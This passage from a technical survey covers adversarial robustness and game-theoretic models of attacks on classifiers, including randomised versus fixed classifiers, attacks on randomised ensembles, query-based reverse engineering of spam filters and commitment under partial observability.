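| | Best robust accuracy | Ten most robust networks, average on unaltered images | Best ordinary network on unaltered images |
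|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 93.65% | 99.50% |
| ImageNet | 62.12% | 77.94% | 91.00% |

The ten most robust networks are about 6 points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 13 points less accurate on ImageNet. Some of that gap comes from differences in architecture. When Bunzel compared all the robust networks on the ImageNet list with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design, the robust ones were 8.5 points less accurate on average, about half their average gap to the best ordinary network. Part of the gap may also be avoidable. Gao and colleagues retrained a small robust network on unaltered images while allowing its weights to change by at most 3%. Its accuracy on unaltered images rose from 72.2% to 75.4%, and its robust accuracy stayed at about 40%.

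Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2017 under their own PGD attack, which was less demanding than AutoAttack. By 2024 the record was 73.71%, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), and the newest CIFAR-10 networks in Bunzel's data date from that year. The current leader has the same architecture as the 2024 network, the very large WideResNet-94-16. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the 2024 network first, so the order at the top depends on the version of the leaderboard. Small differences in score mean little, since that 2026 paper tested on a quarter of the images, left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks, and got scores about half a point higher than the leaderboard's.

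The network with the CIFAR-10 record misclassifies 24.72% of the test images, either without an attack or under a known one. This figure is a lower bound on the adversarial risk on the test set, since the record does not prove that the network is robust on the other 75.28%.

Perfect robust accuracy may also be impossible. The 2024 paper fitted curves to the results for networks and training sets of many sizes and found that robust accuracy levels off below 100%, however much computing power goes into training. People who were shown the altered images that the paper's best network got wrong also failed to classify many of them. Some changes of at most 8/255 per pixel apparently make a small photograph unrecognisable or turn it into a picture of something else. For those images, the objective penalises the classifier for not predicting a label that no longer fits the picture.

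## When the order of moves changes the outcome: deterministic and randomised classifiers

Committing to one fixed network, as in adversarial training, can leave the classifier worse off than moving second would. Choosing its rule at random can reduce this disadvantage. For several years researchers disagreed about whether a randomised classifier can be more robust than every fixed one. Most of the apparent conflict between their theorems came from different assumptions about which classifiers are available and what the attacker wants.

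### Three values of one game

Meunier and colleagues study a mixture $\mu$, which is a probability distribution over a set $\Theta$ of fixed classifiers. The provider draws a classifier $\theta$ from $\mu$ for each input, and the attacker knows $\mu$ but not the draw. An attack moves every input by at most ε, possibly at random, and leaves its true class alone. This turns the original data distribution into a new one, $Q$. If $\mathcal A$ is the set of all distributions the attacker can produce in this way, the game has three values:

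$$D=\max_{Q\in\mathcal A}\inf_{\mu}\mathbb E_{Q,\mu}[\ell],\qquad V_{\text{rand}}=\inf_{\mu}\max_{Q\in\mathcal A}\mathbb E_{Q,\mu}[\ell],\qquad V_{\text{det}}=\inf_{\theta\in\Theta}\max_{Q\in\mathcal A}\mathbb E_{Q}[\ell].$$

$D$ is the classifier's loss if the attacker moves first, $V_{\text{rand}}$ is its loss if the attacker responds to a mixture of classifiers, and $V_{\text{det}}$ is its loss if the attacker responds to a single fixed classifier. They satisfy $D\le V_{\text{rand}}\le V_{\text{det}}$. The first inequality holds because moving second is never a disadvantage, and the second because a fixed classifier is a mixture with all its weight on one member. A classifier that moves second gains nothing by randomising, so $V_{\text{det}}-D$ is the duality gap of the game without mixtures.

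The main theorem is that $D=V_{\text{rand}}$. Since the game isn't finite, Meunier and colleagues use Fan's minimax theorem instead of von Neumann's. Fan's theorem needs only one player's strategy set to be compact, and they prove this for the attacker's set, $\mathcal A$. The set is convex because choosing at random between two permitted attacks is itself a permitted attack. It is compact, roughly, because no input can move further than ε, so a sequence of permitted attacks can't converge to a forbidden one.

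The loss has to be bounded and upper semicontinuous in the input. Upper semicontinuity means the loss at a point is never lower than the limit of the losses around it. Counting errors meets both conditions if the classifiers' scores are continuous and a tie counts as an error. Cross-entropy is unbounded, so the theorem covers it only if something else keeps it bounded.

Under these conditions a worst attack always exists, but a best mixture of classifiers may exist only as a limit, so the Nash equilibrium may be only approximate. The equilibrium is exact when there are finitely many classifiers. The duality gap also disappears without mixtures if the loss is convex in the classifier's parameters and the set of parameters is convex. This convex case doesn't help much here, because earlier work had shown that no convex loss is a good substitute for classification errors under attack.

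### An example with three points

Meunier and colleagues motivate mixtures with a small example on a line. Half of all inputs are at 0 and belong to class −1. The other half belong to class +1 and are split evenly between the points −1 and 1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. One classifier assigns class +1 to the left of −1/2, the other assigns it to the right of 1/2, and each assigns class −1 everywhere else.

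Against the first classifier, the attacker moves the inputs at 0 to −1 and the inputs at −1 to 0. The classifier already gets the inputs at 1 wrong, so its adversarial risk is 1. The second classifier also has an adversarial risk of 1, by the same argument with left and right swapped. If the provider picks one of the two at random, the attacker can still move both groups of class +1 to 0, where both classifiers answer −1. But moving an input at 0 to the left fools only the first classifier, and moving it to the right fools only the second.

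| Classifier | Errors on class −1 under attack | Errors on class +1 under attack | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either classifier alone | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Even mixture of the two | 50% | 100% | 3/4 |
| Always answers −1 | 0% | 100% | 1/2 |

With only these two classifiers to choose from, $V_{\text{det}}=1$ and $V_{\text{rand}}=D=3/4$. To achieve 3/4 when moving first, the attacker has to randomise too and send the inputs at 0 left or right with equal probability.

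The last row shows a classifier outside the original pair. It ignores its input, so no attack affects it, and it beats the mixture. No classifier can do better, because the attacker can move every input to 0, where half of them belong to each class. The three values are therefore all 1/2 if the provider may use any classifier, and randomising helped only because both classifiers in the original pair were so bad.

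### Two classes

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, proved that this is no accident. For any randomised classifier with two classes, some fixed classifier has an adversarial risk that is at least as low, or comes as close to that as one likes. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the randomised classifier answers +1 on input $x$, and let $h^\alpha$ be the fixed classifier that answers +1 whenever $h(x)>\alpha$. Then

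$$R_{\text{adv}}(h)\ \ge\ \int_0^1 R_{\text{adv}}(h^\alpha)\,d\alpha\ \ge\ \inf_\alpha R_{\text{adv}}(h^\alpha).$$

To see why, suppose the provider draws the threshold α uniformly between 0 and 1. The chance of answering +1 on a given input is then exactly $h(x)$, as before. An attacker who wants a class −1 input to pass as +1 moves it to where $h$ is highest. If any permitted change gets the input over a particular threshold, this one does too, so the attacker would gain nothing by learning α. The randomised classifier's risk is therefore the average of the risks of its thresholds, and at least one threshold is no worse than average. (If $h$ has no highest point within reach, the average can only be lower.)

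In the three-point example, $h$ is 0 between −1/2 and 1/2, and 1/2 outside that interval. Thresholds below 1/2 give a classifier that outputs +1 everywhere outside the interval, with a risk of 1. Higher thresholds give the classifier that always outputs −1, with a risk of 1/2. The average risk is 3/4.

If $h$ comes from a mixture of $M$ classifiers, each threshold corresponds to a weighted vote among them, and with equal weights there are only $M$ different votes. A provider could in principle test them all and use the best one, but that vote may not belong to the set of classifiers the provider started with. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that mixing never helps if the set is closed under union and intersection, meaning that for any two classifiers in the set, it also contains the one that outputs +1 when either does and the one that outputs +1 when both do. Linear classifiers in the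 plane don't meet this condition. In one of their examples, with four points, the best linear classifier has an adversarial risk of 1/3, while a mixture of two achieves 1/4.

Drawing one classifier instead of holding a vote also saves computation. A vote has to run every network on each input, while a randomised ensemble runs only one, which *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes as the method's main attraction.

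*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* proves that, with two classes and a practically unlimited choice of classifiers, the game has a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, so neither side gains or loses by moving first. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot and colleagues, 2020) studies a game with a regularised objective, which subtracts a penalty for the attack itself from the attacker's gain. That game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, and for any fixed classifier, some mixture of classifiers does better. A penalty can make randomising worthwhile. Suppose the attacker gains 1 from an error and incurs a penalty of 0.6 for altering an input. An alteration that always works is then worth making, but one that works half the time is not. A classifier that relies on this is safe only if the attacker really incurs the penalty, so the advantage of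 randomising is not a bound that holds for every permitted change.

### More than two classes

With three or more classes, the threshold argument no longer holds, and a mixture can beat every fixed classifier. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, work out when this happens for data consisting of finitely many points. Two inputs of different classes are in conflict if the attacker can move both to the same place. A fixed classifier assigns a single label there, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

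One of their examples has five equally likely inputs in a ring, each in conflict only with its two neighbours. A deterministic classifier can protect at most two inputs, since any three would include a pair of neighbours, so its adversarial risk is at least 3/5. A randomised classifier can choose each of two neighbours' classes with probability 1/2 wherever their perturbation sets overlap. It is then right at least half the time on every input, so its risk is 1/2. No mixture can do better, because the probabilities of being right on two neighbours can't add up to more than 1.

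Three classes can produce this ring, but two can't, because neighbours have to belong to different classes and two classes can't alternate around an odd number of places.

The gap can be larger. Suppose three inputs of different classes conflict in pairs, meaning that the attacker can move any two of them to the same point, but cannot move all three to one point. A fixed classifier can protect only one of them and has a risk of 2/3, while a randomised one again achieves 1/2. With $n$ inputs that conflict in pairs but never in threes, the risks are $1-1/n$ and 1/2, so the gap approaches 1/2 as $n$ grows. The 2025 paper also constructs examples whose gap approaches 1/2. It proves that randomisation can help only if the conflicts contain one of three patterns. The first is a ring of at least four inputs in which each input conflicts only with its two neighbours. The second is the same pattern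 with conflicts and non-conflicts swapped. The third is a group in which every pair conflicts but the attacker cannot move all the members to one point.

These patterns are necessary but not sufficient for a gap, and according to the paper, there is probably no fast test for whether a given set of data has one. The best randomised risk can be found with a linear program, but the best fixed risk requires an integer program, which is usually much harder to solve. *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (2024) calls the step to probabilistic classifiers "typically unavoidable" in adversarial problems with many classes. These results show that a gap can exist, but the examples are a few isolated points and don't indicate how large the gap is for photographs.

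### Attackers who gain more from some inputs than others

Even with two classes, randomising can lower the defender's guaranteed loss if the attacker's payoff depends on more than classification errors. This can happen in the game from *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, where the attacker keeps the reward even when caught and the defender's loss is the attacker's payoff plus a penalty for false alarms.

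Suppose there are only two kinds of input, one with a reward of 3 and one with a reward of 1, and the attacker loses 4 if detected. Few ordinary users produce high-reward inputs, so the defender loses 1 to false alarms by flagging those, compared with 4 by flagging low-reward inputs.

| Rule | Attacker's best choice | Attacker's payoff | False-alarm cost | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | high | 3 | 0 | 3 |
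| Flag high-reward inputs | low | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Flag low-reward inputs | high | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Flag everything | high | −1 | 5 | 4 |
| Flag high-reward inputs half the time | either | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The best fixed rule loses 2 and the random rule loses 1.5. This is consistent with the theorem about thresholds, which assumes that the attacker's best move is the same against every threshold. Here the best move depends on which rule is drawn. An attacker who knew the drawn rule would send a low-reward input if the rule flagged high-reward ones, and a high-reward input if it didn't.

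The paper proves that the defender needs only threshold rules of this kind, which flag every input whose reward to the attacker is above some level. For $n$ possible inputs, this reduces the number of classifiers to consider from $2^n$ to $n+1$. The defender's probabilities for the thresholds must keep the attacker indifferent between the inputs it uses. For any two of those inputs, the chances of detection must therefore differ by the difference in reward divided by the attacker's penalty for detection, which in the example is (3 − 1)/4 = 1/2. Among inputs that the defender flags only some of the time, the attacker imitates ordinary users by choosing each input in proportion to how often they produce it.

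*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) reaches a similar solution in a related model, where the defender draws an operating point at random from a family of optimal threshold classifiers. Vorobeychik and Li studied a narrower choice in 2014. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, they compared two given classifiers and asked when a defender should use just one and when to choose between them with equal probability. Unlike the models based on perturbation sets, all the threshold models require the defender to know what each input is worth to the attacker.

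### Randomised ensembles put to the test

Researchers have tried to achieve the gain that the theory allows by training several networks and picking one at random for each image. In 2021 Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 against attacks on the whole mixture. Robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 was a little over one percentage point higher than for a single adversarially trained network. They kept the better of two runs for each mixture, so this small gain is weak evidence that randomising helps. Training two networks took about four times as long as training one, and training four took about twelve times as long.

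Pinot and colleagues reported a much larger gain with a method that trains a second network on images altered to fool the first. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that the gain came from a weak test. The usual attack on an ensemble runs PGD on the average loss of its members, because the attacker doesn't know which member the provider will draw, but the change that raises this average most may fool none of them.

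Suppose a defender chooses at random, with equal probability, between two linear classifiers that give an input the scores $x_1+0.9$ and $x_2+0.9$. Both correctly assign the input (0, 0) to class +1. The attacker can move the input a distance of 1. Lowering $x_1$ by 1 reduces the first score to −0.1, which fools that classifier, so this change works half the time. Lowering both features by 0.71 leaves both scores at about 0.19, so this change never works. But the average logistic loss is 0.60 for the second change and only 0.54 for the first, so an attack that maximises the average loss would select the second change over the first.

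Their own attack, ARC, goes through the networks one at a time. It looks for a change that fools the current network, and keeps the change only if the ensemble's expected accuracy doesn't rise. The table shows robust accuracy in percent for ensembles of two networks trained with Pinot and colleagues' method.

| Data and network | Single network, PGD | Ensemble, PGD on average loss | Ensemble, ARC |
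|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.7 | 61.6 | 47.4 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9 | 63.9 | 48.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3 | 35.9 | 19.5 |

A gain of 10 to 15 points becomes a loss of 3 to 5. The single networks were tested with a different attack from the one in the last column, but Dbouk and Shanbhag also varied the probability of drawing each member and tested every setting with ARC. The ensemble was always most robust when it drew the first network every time, which makes it a single network. Giving PGD ten random restarts made it slightly less effective against the ensemble, as expected if it was optimising the wrong objective. Another ensemble, of three networks trained to have different weaknesses, fell from 43% to 15%.

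A formula for the risk of a mixture, from Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, helps to explain these results. Suppose two classifiers have adversarial risks $r_1\le r_2$, and let $m$ be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either one but can't fool both with the same change. If the provider draws the better classifier with probability $p\ge 1/2$, the adversarial risk of the mixture is

$$p\,r_1+(1-p)(r_2-m).$$

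Mixing therefore helps only if $m$ is larger than $r_2-r_1$. In the three-point example, both risks are 1 and $m$ is 1/2, so an even mixture again has a risk of 3/4. Pinot and colleagues trained the second network in their ensembles only on attacks against the first, so it probably resisted attacks on itself poorly. In that case $r_2-r_1$ would be large, and the networks' different weaknesses could hardly offset it.

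### Repeated attempts

Even when measured correctly, $V_{\text{rand}}$ covers only one attempt per input. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2 and the provider makes an independent draw each time, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is $1-(1/2)^5$, or about 0.97. The average is the right measure when the attacker cares mainly about the share of attempts that succeed, as a sender of bulk mail may. But an attacker who needs to get only one malicious file past a scanner can keep trying.

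Two classifiers with the same adversarial risk can differ greatly in this respect. For example, a fixed classifier might fail on 10% of inputs, while a randomised one fails on every input with probability 10%.

| Attempts on the same input | Fixed: inputs that get through at least once | Random: inputs that get through at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% |
| 20 | 10% | 88% |

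The fixed classifier has an advantage only if the attacker must start from one original input. An attacker who can choose among many messages will soon find one of the vulnerable 10%.

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this effect the "Nag Factor", a term for children's habit of asking until their parents give in. They measured it on randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. Their attacker resubmits the same CIFAR-10 test image without optimising it. Accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew when each submission got new noise, even with the standard 100 copies per vote. A version that always used the same noise gave the same answer every time, so its accuracy stayed level.

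Fixing the noise could have made the classifier easier to attack by other means, because an attacker who knows the noise can tailor a change to it. Lucas and colleagues tested this by running PGD on random and fixed versions of three defences. The two versions were equally robust for randomised smoothing with about five or more noisy copies, and almost equally robust for a defence that uses an energy model to nudge noisy images towards more typical ones. The third defence, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model. It scored 88% with new noise each time and 67% with a fixed pattern.

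Lucas and colleagues emphasise that most of DiffPure's robustness remains without randomness, though the 21-point loss is still substantial. But alternating between two fixed patterns brought the score back up to 83%, and three were enough to match the original. A defence that cycles through three known patterns is easy to predict. Some of the difference may therefore arise because PGD works poorly against a target that changes between steps, and a better attack might remove it, as ARC did for ensembles.

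A provider can also turn a randomised classifier into a fixed one by making a number of draws in advance and always taking their majority answer. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that, with high probability over the draws, the adversarial loss of the resulting classifier is closely related to that of the original. Suppose there are enough draws for the vote to reproduce the original probabilities closely across every perturbation set. An input whose worst perturbation is misclassified 40% of the time is then never misclassified, while one whose worst perturbation is misclassified 60% of the time always can be. If the randomised classifier has an adversarial risk of 10%, at most 20% of inputs can have a worst-case error probability of 1/2 or more. The fixed classifier's adversarial risk is therefore at most about 20%, however often the attacker resubmits the same input.

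## What the attacker knows about the classifier

An attacker who keeps submitting variations of an input learns something from every verdict, and after enough attempts may know the classifier well. Most real attackers know more about the classifier than the simultaneous model assumes, but less than the Stackelberg model with the classifier as leader assumes. A spammer may know which words a filter looks for but not how it weighs them, may be able to test messages on it, or may have studied last month's version. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) studies games in which the attacker can observe some aspects of the defender's actions but not others.

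### Learning a filter by testing it

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that the 2004 spam game gave the spammer perfect knowledge of the filter. Their attacker knows the features but must learn the rest by sending messages and seeing which ones the filter blocks. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks, one that it lets through, and an ideal message, which makes the best sales pitch. Other messages are less useful to the attacker the further they are from the ideal. In the simplest version, this distance is the number of words that differ.

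The attacker doesn't need a copy of the filter, only a message $x$ that gets through and costs at most $k$ times as much as the cheapest one that does:

$$h(x)=0,\qquad \text{cost}(x)\ \le\ k\cdot\min_{x':\,h(x')=0}\text{cost}(x'),$$

where $h(x)=0$ means that the filter lets $x$ through. Lowd and Meek call a class of classifiers "ACRE $k$-learnable" (for adversarial classifier reverse engineering) if some algorithm always finds such a message in a polynomial number of queries. The number may grow with the number of features and with the length of the descriptions of the classifier and the starting messages, but not exponentially.

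An attacker can easily learn a linear filter if the features can take any value. The attacker turns a blocked message into a permitted one, changing one feature at a time, until the filter's decision changes. The last feature changed must have some weight. By adjusting it in ever smaller steps, the attacker finds a message almost exactly on the threshold, then moves that feature by one unit. For every other feature, the attacker measures how large a change brings the message back to the threshold. If half a unit is enough, that feature has twice the weight of the first. The lowest-cost disguise changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, and the attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as they like.

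Words are harder to handle because a message either contains a word or doesn't. Lowd and Meek prove that even finding out whether a particular word can ever change the classifier's decision is NP-hard. But the attacker can do well without knowing this. Starting from the message that gets through, the attacker undoes its differences from the ideal message one by one, as long as it still gets through, and then tries to replace two differences with a single new one. When neither step works any more, the message has at most twice as many differences as necessary. If a message with fewer than half as many differences could get through, its most helpful change would help more than the two least helpful changes in the current message combined, so another replacement would be possible.

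Lowd and Meek tried this on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with 1,000 runs for each filter and word list.

| Filter | Words the attacker could try | Median words changed | Median cost relative to the minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
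| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 | 95,000 |

No disguise cost more than 1.5 times the minimum. The table excludes runs in which the attacker never found a word that changed the verdict, which were 16% for naive Bayes and 28% for maximum entropy. A provider might well notice 100,000 test messages, but Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm behind these counts to be easy to analyse, and they say that an attacker who knows something about spam could manage with significantly fewer. A provider therefore can't use the counts to decide how many tests are safe to allow.

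An attacker can also use the verdicts to train a substitute, a model that imitates the filter, and then search for disguises that fool it without sending anything. The spammer in the repeated 2004 game did this after every round. A disguise that fools the substitute may still fail on the real filter, especially if the provider has since retrained it. Lowd and Meek left open whether knowledge of the current filter helps against later versions.

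### A slightly blurred view of the leader

Even if the attacker's tests are nearly always right, the leader can lose all of the advantage of commitment. Bagwell (1995) found this effect of slight noise in *Commitment and observability in games*. His example, as Turocy (2016) presents it in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, is strategically equivalent to the four-outcome game from the beginning. The leader's payoffs are 3 higher in every outcome, and the follower's differ only in ways that don't affect any choice.

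Suppose the leader in that game plays b, hoping for a payoff of 2 instead of the Nash payoff of 1, but the follower sees the move correctly only 99% of the time. A follower who is sure that the leader plays b will dismiss any sighting of a as an error and play d. But then the leader can switch to a and get 3. So there is no equilibrium in which the leader plays b for certain, and the only equilibrium in pure strategies is (a, c). A spammer who is convinced that a provider uses a particular filter would likewise ignore a test result that suggested otherwise, and this would tempt the provider to change the filter.

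Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies. If the follower sees the leader's move correctly 99% of the time, there is also an equilibrium in which the leader plays b 99% of the time. The follower always plays d after seeing b, and plays d 49% of the time after seeing a. The leader gets 1.99, almost the full value of committing to b. Turocy's calculations show that an equilibrium of this type exists as long as the follower's accuracy is at least 75%. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the point to more players by showing that, except for special payoffs, a game with slight noise always has some equilibrium close to an equilibrium of the game without noise.

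We can't tell from theory alone which equilibrium people will play. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) had students play a version of the same game for real money. With 1% noise, 13 of 20 leaders chose the equivalent of b in the first round and 19 of 20 in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. The groups were small, but with experience the leaders moved towards commitment and away from Bagwell's prediction.

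Costly observation causes a similar problem. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if the follower has to pay even a little to see the leader's move, the equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are the same as if the move were invisible, because a follower who already knows what the leader will do has no reason to pay. Commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational. Testing a filter also takes resources, so a provider who wants spammers to respond to a commitment may have to make that commitment easy to observe.

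### An attacker who may or may not have looked

Korzhyk and colleagues propose a different model, in which the attacker sees the leader's mixed strategy exactly with probability $p$ and otherwise sees nothing. The leader must commit without knowing whether the attacker will see the strategy. The model reduces to the Stackelberg game at $p=1$ and to the simultaneous game at $p=0$. For values of $p$ in between, the leader's best strategy may be neither a Stackelberg strategy nor a Nash strategy. They prove that if a Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy, as in security games with one attack and divisible schedules, it remains an equilibrium strategy at every $p$. For other games, they suggest solving the model on a grid of possible mixed strategies, which quickly becomes impractical as the game grows.

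In the four-outcome game, committing to a and b with equal probability gives the leader 2.5 if the follower sees it and plays d. If a blind follower plays c, the leader gets 0.5. The expected payoff is

$$2.5\,p+0.5\,(1-p)=0.5+2p.$$

Always playing a gives the leader 1 whether or not the follower observes the commitment, so the half-and-half commitment is better for the leader only if $p$ exceeds 1/4. The threshold would be the same if a follower who didn't observe the commitment played d, because that would add 2 to the leader's payoff under either strategy.

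A leader who believes that $p$ is 0.5 will therefore mix the two options equally and expect a payoff of 1.5. If $p$ is really 0.1, the leader gets 0.7. A mail provider would have trouble estimating $p$, since it usually can't tell a spammer who has studied the filter from one who got lucky.

### A limited number of observations

Followers who watch a randomising leader usually see some of its past draws, not the probabilities. Suppose the follower in the four-outcome game has seen 25 draws and responds to the observed frequencies. Under the half-and-half commitment, there is a 50% chance that a has come up more often than b, in which case the follower plays c. The leader gets 1.5 on average instead of 2.5. More observations don't help, because any odd number of draws gives the same result.

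*Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* addresses this by moving the commitment away from the point where the follower is indifferent. If the leader plays *a* only 40% of the time, a follower who sees 25 draws reaches the wrong conclusion in about 15% of cases, and the leader's payoff is about 2.09. With more observations, the leader can safely move closer to 50%, and the payoff approaches 2.5.

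This fragility is typical of mixed commitments. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, fix the follower's payoffs and draw the leader's at random from a continuous distribution. With probability one, the leader's best commitment is then either pure or unstable. A commitment is unstable if the follower has another best response that gives the leader less. Zero-sum games are an exception, because all of the follower's best responses give the leader the same payoff.

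Some followers see only their own payoffs, like a spammer who sees only which of their messages get through. In *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026), the follower uses UCB1, a standard learning rule that adds a bonus to each option's average payoff, with larger bonuses for options tried less often, and picks the option with the highest total. The averages include all past rounds, so the leader can shape them and then change its strategy. For example, a provider might let one kind of spam through for a while, then start blocking it while spammers keep sending it. But the main theorem assumes the leader knows both sides' payoffs and can see the follower's running averages, which is much more than most providers know about spammers.

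### What ignorance does to a guarantee

In a zero-sum game, a bound computed for a fully informed attacker also holds for one who knows less. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, prove this for security games in two lines, and the argument works for classifiers too. Whatever the attacker knows or wrongly believes, they end up choosing some permitted attack $t$, perhaps at random. For a classifier strategy $s$, every permitted attack satisfies

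$$L(s,t)\ \le\ \max_{t'}L(s,t'),$$

so the average over the attacks they might choose satisfies it as well. A proven bound on adversarial risk therefore covers attackers who rely on queries, a substitute or an old copy of the classifier, as long as they stay within the perturbation set.

A defender who prepares for a fully informed attacker may get a lower payoff if the attacker is in fact poorly informed. Blum and colleagues bound this loss for zero-sum security games where the attacker has seen $k$ draws. With ten guards who each cover one target, and payoffs between −1 and 1, the bound is about 0.53 for 100 draws and 0.07 for 10,000. But if the guards can cover a huge number of targets compared with $k$, the defender may lose almost half a unit. That case may be closer to a randomised filter, which blocks an enormous number of possible messages.

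A bound that relies on secrecy holds only while the secret is kept. Lowd and Meek describe a classifier that lets through exactly two messages, one of which the attacker prefers. With 30 yes-or-no features there are about a billion possible messages, so an attacker who knows only the less preferred one would need about half a billion tests on average to find the other. The bound holds against attackers who can only send tests, but it fails as soon as someone reveals the preferred message.

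Randomised classifiers also depend on keeping the draw secret. The defender who flagged high-reward inputs half the time lost 1.5, compared with 2 for the best fixed rule. If the attacker learns the draw, the loss is 3 when the rule flags nothing and 2 when it flags high-reward inputs. The average is 2.5, so the fixed rule would have been better. Athanasakos and Perlaza (2024), in *Leveraging Noisy Observations in Zero-Sum Games*, study followers who know the mixture and also get a noisy view of the draw. They show that a leader who plans for the leak does no worse than with the best fixed choice and no better than with a fully hidden draw.

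In general-sum games, giving the attacker less information can raise or lower the leader's payoff. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* has an example in which the leader chooses each of two actions half the time and the Stackelberg value is 0.5. The follower has three responses, which give the leader 0.5, 0 and 1. A follower who knows the probabilities and breaks ties in the leader's favour picks the response that gives the leader 0.5. After seeing a single draw, the follower picks the response that gives the leader 0.5 or the one that gives 1, with equal probability, so the leader averages 0.75. With many draws, the observed frequency is close to one half but often slightly too high, which leads the follower to the response that gives the leader 0. As the number of draws grows, the leader's average approaches 0.25. A provider therefore can't treat a general-sum Stackelberg value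 as a worst case just because real attackers know less than the model assumes.

### Who updates faster

Knowledge of a classifier also goes out of date. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the side that updates more slowly is in effect the leader. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to find their best response to it. But if the provider retrains every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the filter they studied is soon replaced. They do better by choosing messages that will still work after the filter has adapted, which makes them the leader.

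Zrnic and colleagues prove that simple learning methods lead to the corresponding Stackelberg equilibrium in each case. The proofs assume a large difference in speed, smooth payoffs, and senders who do about as well in the long run as their best fixed choice would have.

Both sides may prefer that the senders lead. In one example, senders shift their features by up to 2 units to raise their scores from a linear regression. If the regression leads, they shift by the full 2 units, which adds 0.4 to its error and 0.4 to their scores. If they lead, they shift by only 1 unit, because a larger shift would make the regression rely less on those features. This adds 0.25 to the error and 0.5 to their scores. The order affects the error only because the regression has no constant term with which to subtract a shift that everyone shares. For a logistic classifier where only one class of senders shifts,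 Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side does worse if the senders lead. In simulations, both sides gained clearly in some settings and not at all in others.

In a zero-sum game, the classifier can gain at most the duality gap by following. The gain lasts only while the provider updates faster than the attackers, who can also automate their updates. In a general-sum game, being fast can also do harm. The leader in the four-outcome game gets up to 2.5 by sticking to a mixture that it would rather abandon once the follower has chosen d. If the leader can revise its choice after every move by the follower, it will always switch to a, which restores the Nash outcome and reduces its payoff to 1.

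## When the set of possible changes to the input is only partly known

Providers often know too little about what attackers can change in the input, just as attackers often know too little about the classifier. Nash and Stackelberg models both take the set of possible changes, called the perturbation set, as given. Researchers often choose one that is easy to write down and compute with, such as all changes of at most 8/255 to each pixel, but real attackers don't have to stay within that limit.

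### Smaller sets and larger sets

Suppose we have proved that a classifier's adversarial risk is at most 30% if attackers can replace each input $x$ with anything in $N(x)$. If they really have only a smaller set $N'(x)$ to choose from, the bound still holds, because the maximum over part of a set can't exceed the maximum over all of it:

$$\max_{x'\in N'(x)}\ell(h(x'),y)\ \le\ \max_{x'\in N(x)}\ell(h(x'),y)\quad\text{if } N'(x)\subseteq N(x).$$

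Nothing follows for a larger set, even if it is only slightly larger.

Predictions are more fragile because they can fail even if the attacker has fewer options than expected. In the four-outcome game, if d turns out to be impossible, a leader who mixes a and b equally gets 0.5 instead of the predicted 2.5.

### When some inputs leave the set

A bound can survive a wrong perturbation set if the attacker moves only a few inputs outside it. Let $v$ be a proven bound on the adversarial risk for $N$, and let $q$ be the largest share of inputs that the attacker moves outside $N$. An error on an input that stays inside means that some change in $N(x)$ fools the classifier, which happens for at most a share $v$ of inputs. On the inputs that leave, we assume the worst. Therefore

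$$P(\text{error})=P(\text{error, inside } N)+P(\text{error, outside } N)\ \le\ v+q.$$

With $v=0.30$ and $q=0.20$, the total error is at most 0.50. An attacker can reach this bound by using permitted changes on the vulnerable 30% and forbidden changes on another 20%. If the attacker instead used the forbidden changes on a random 20%, the error would be at most 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44.

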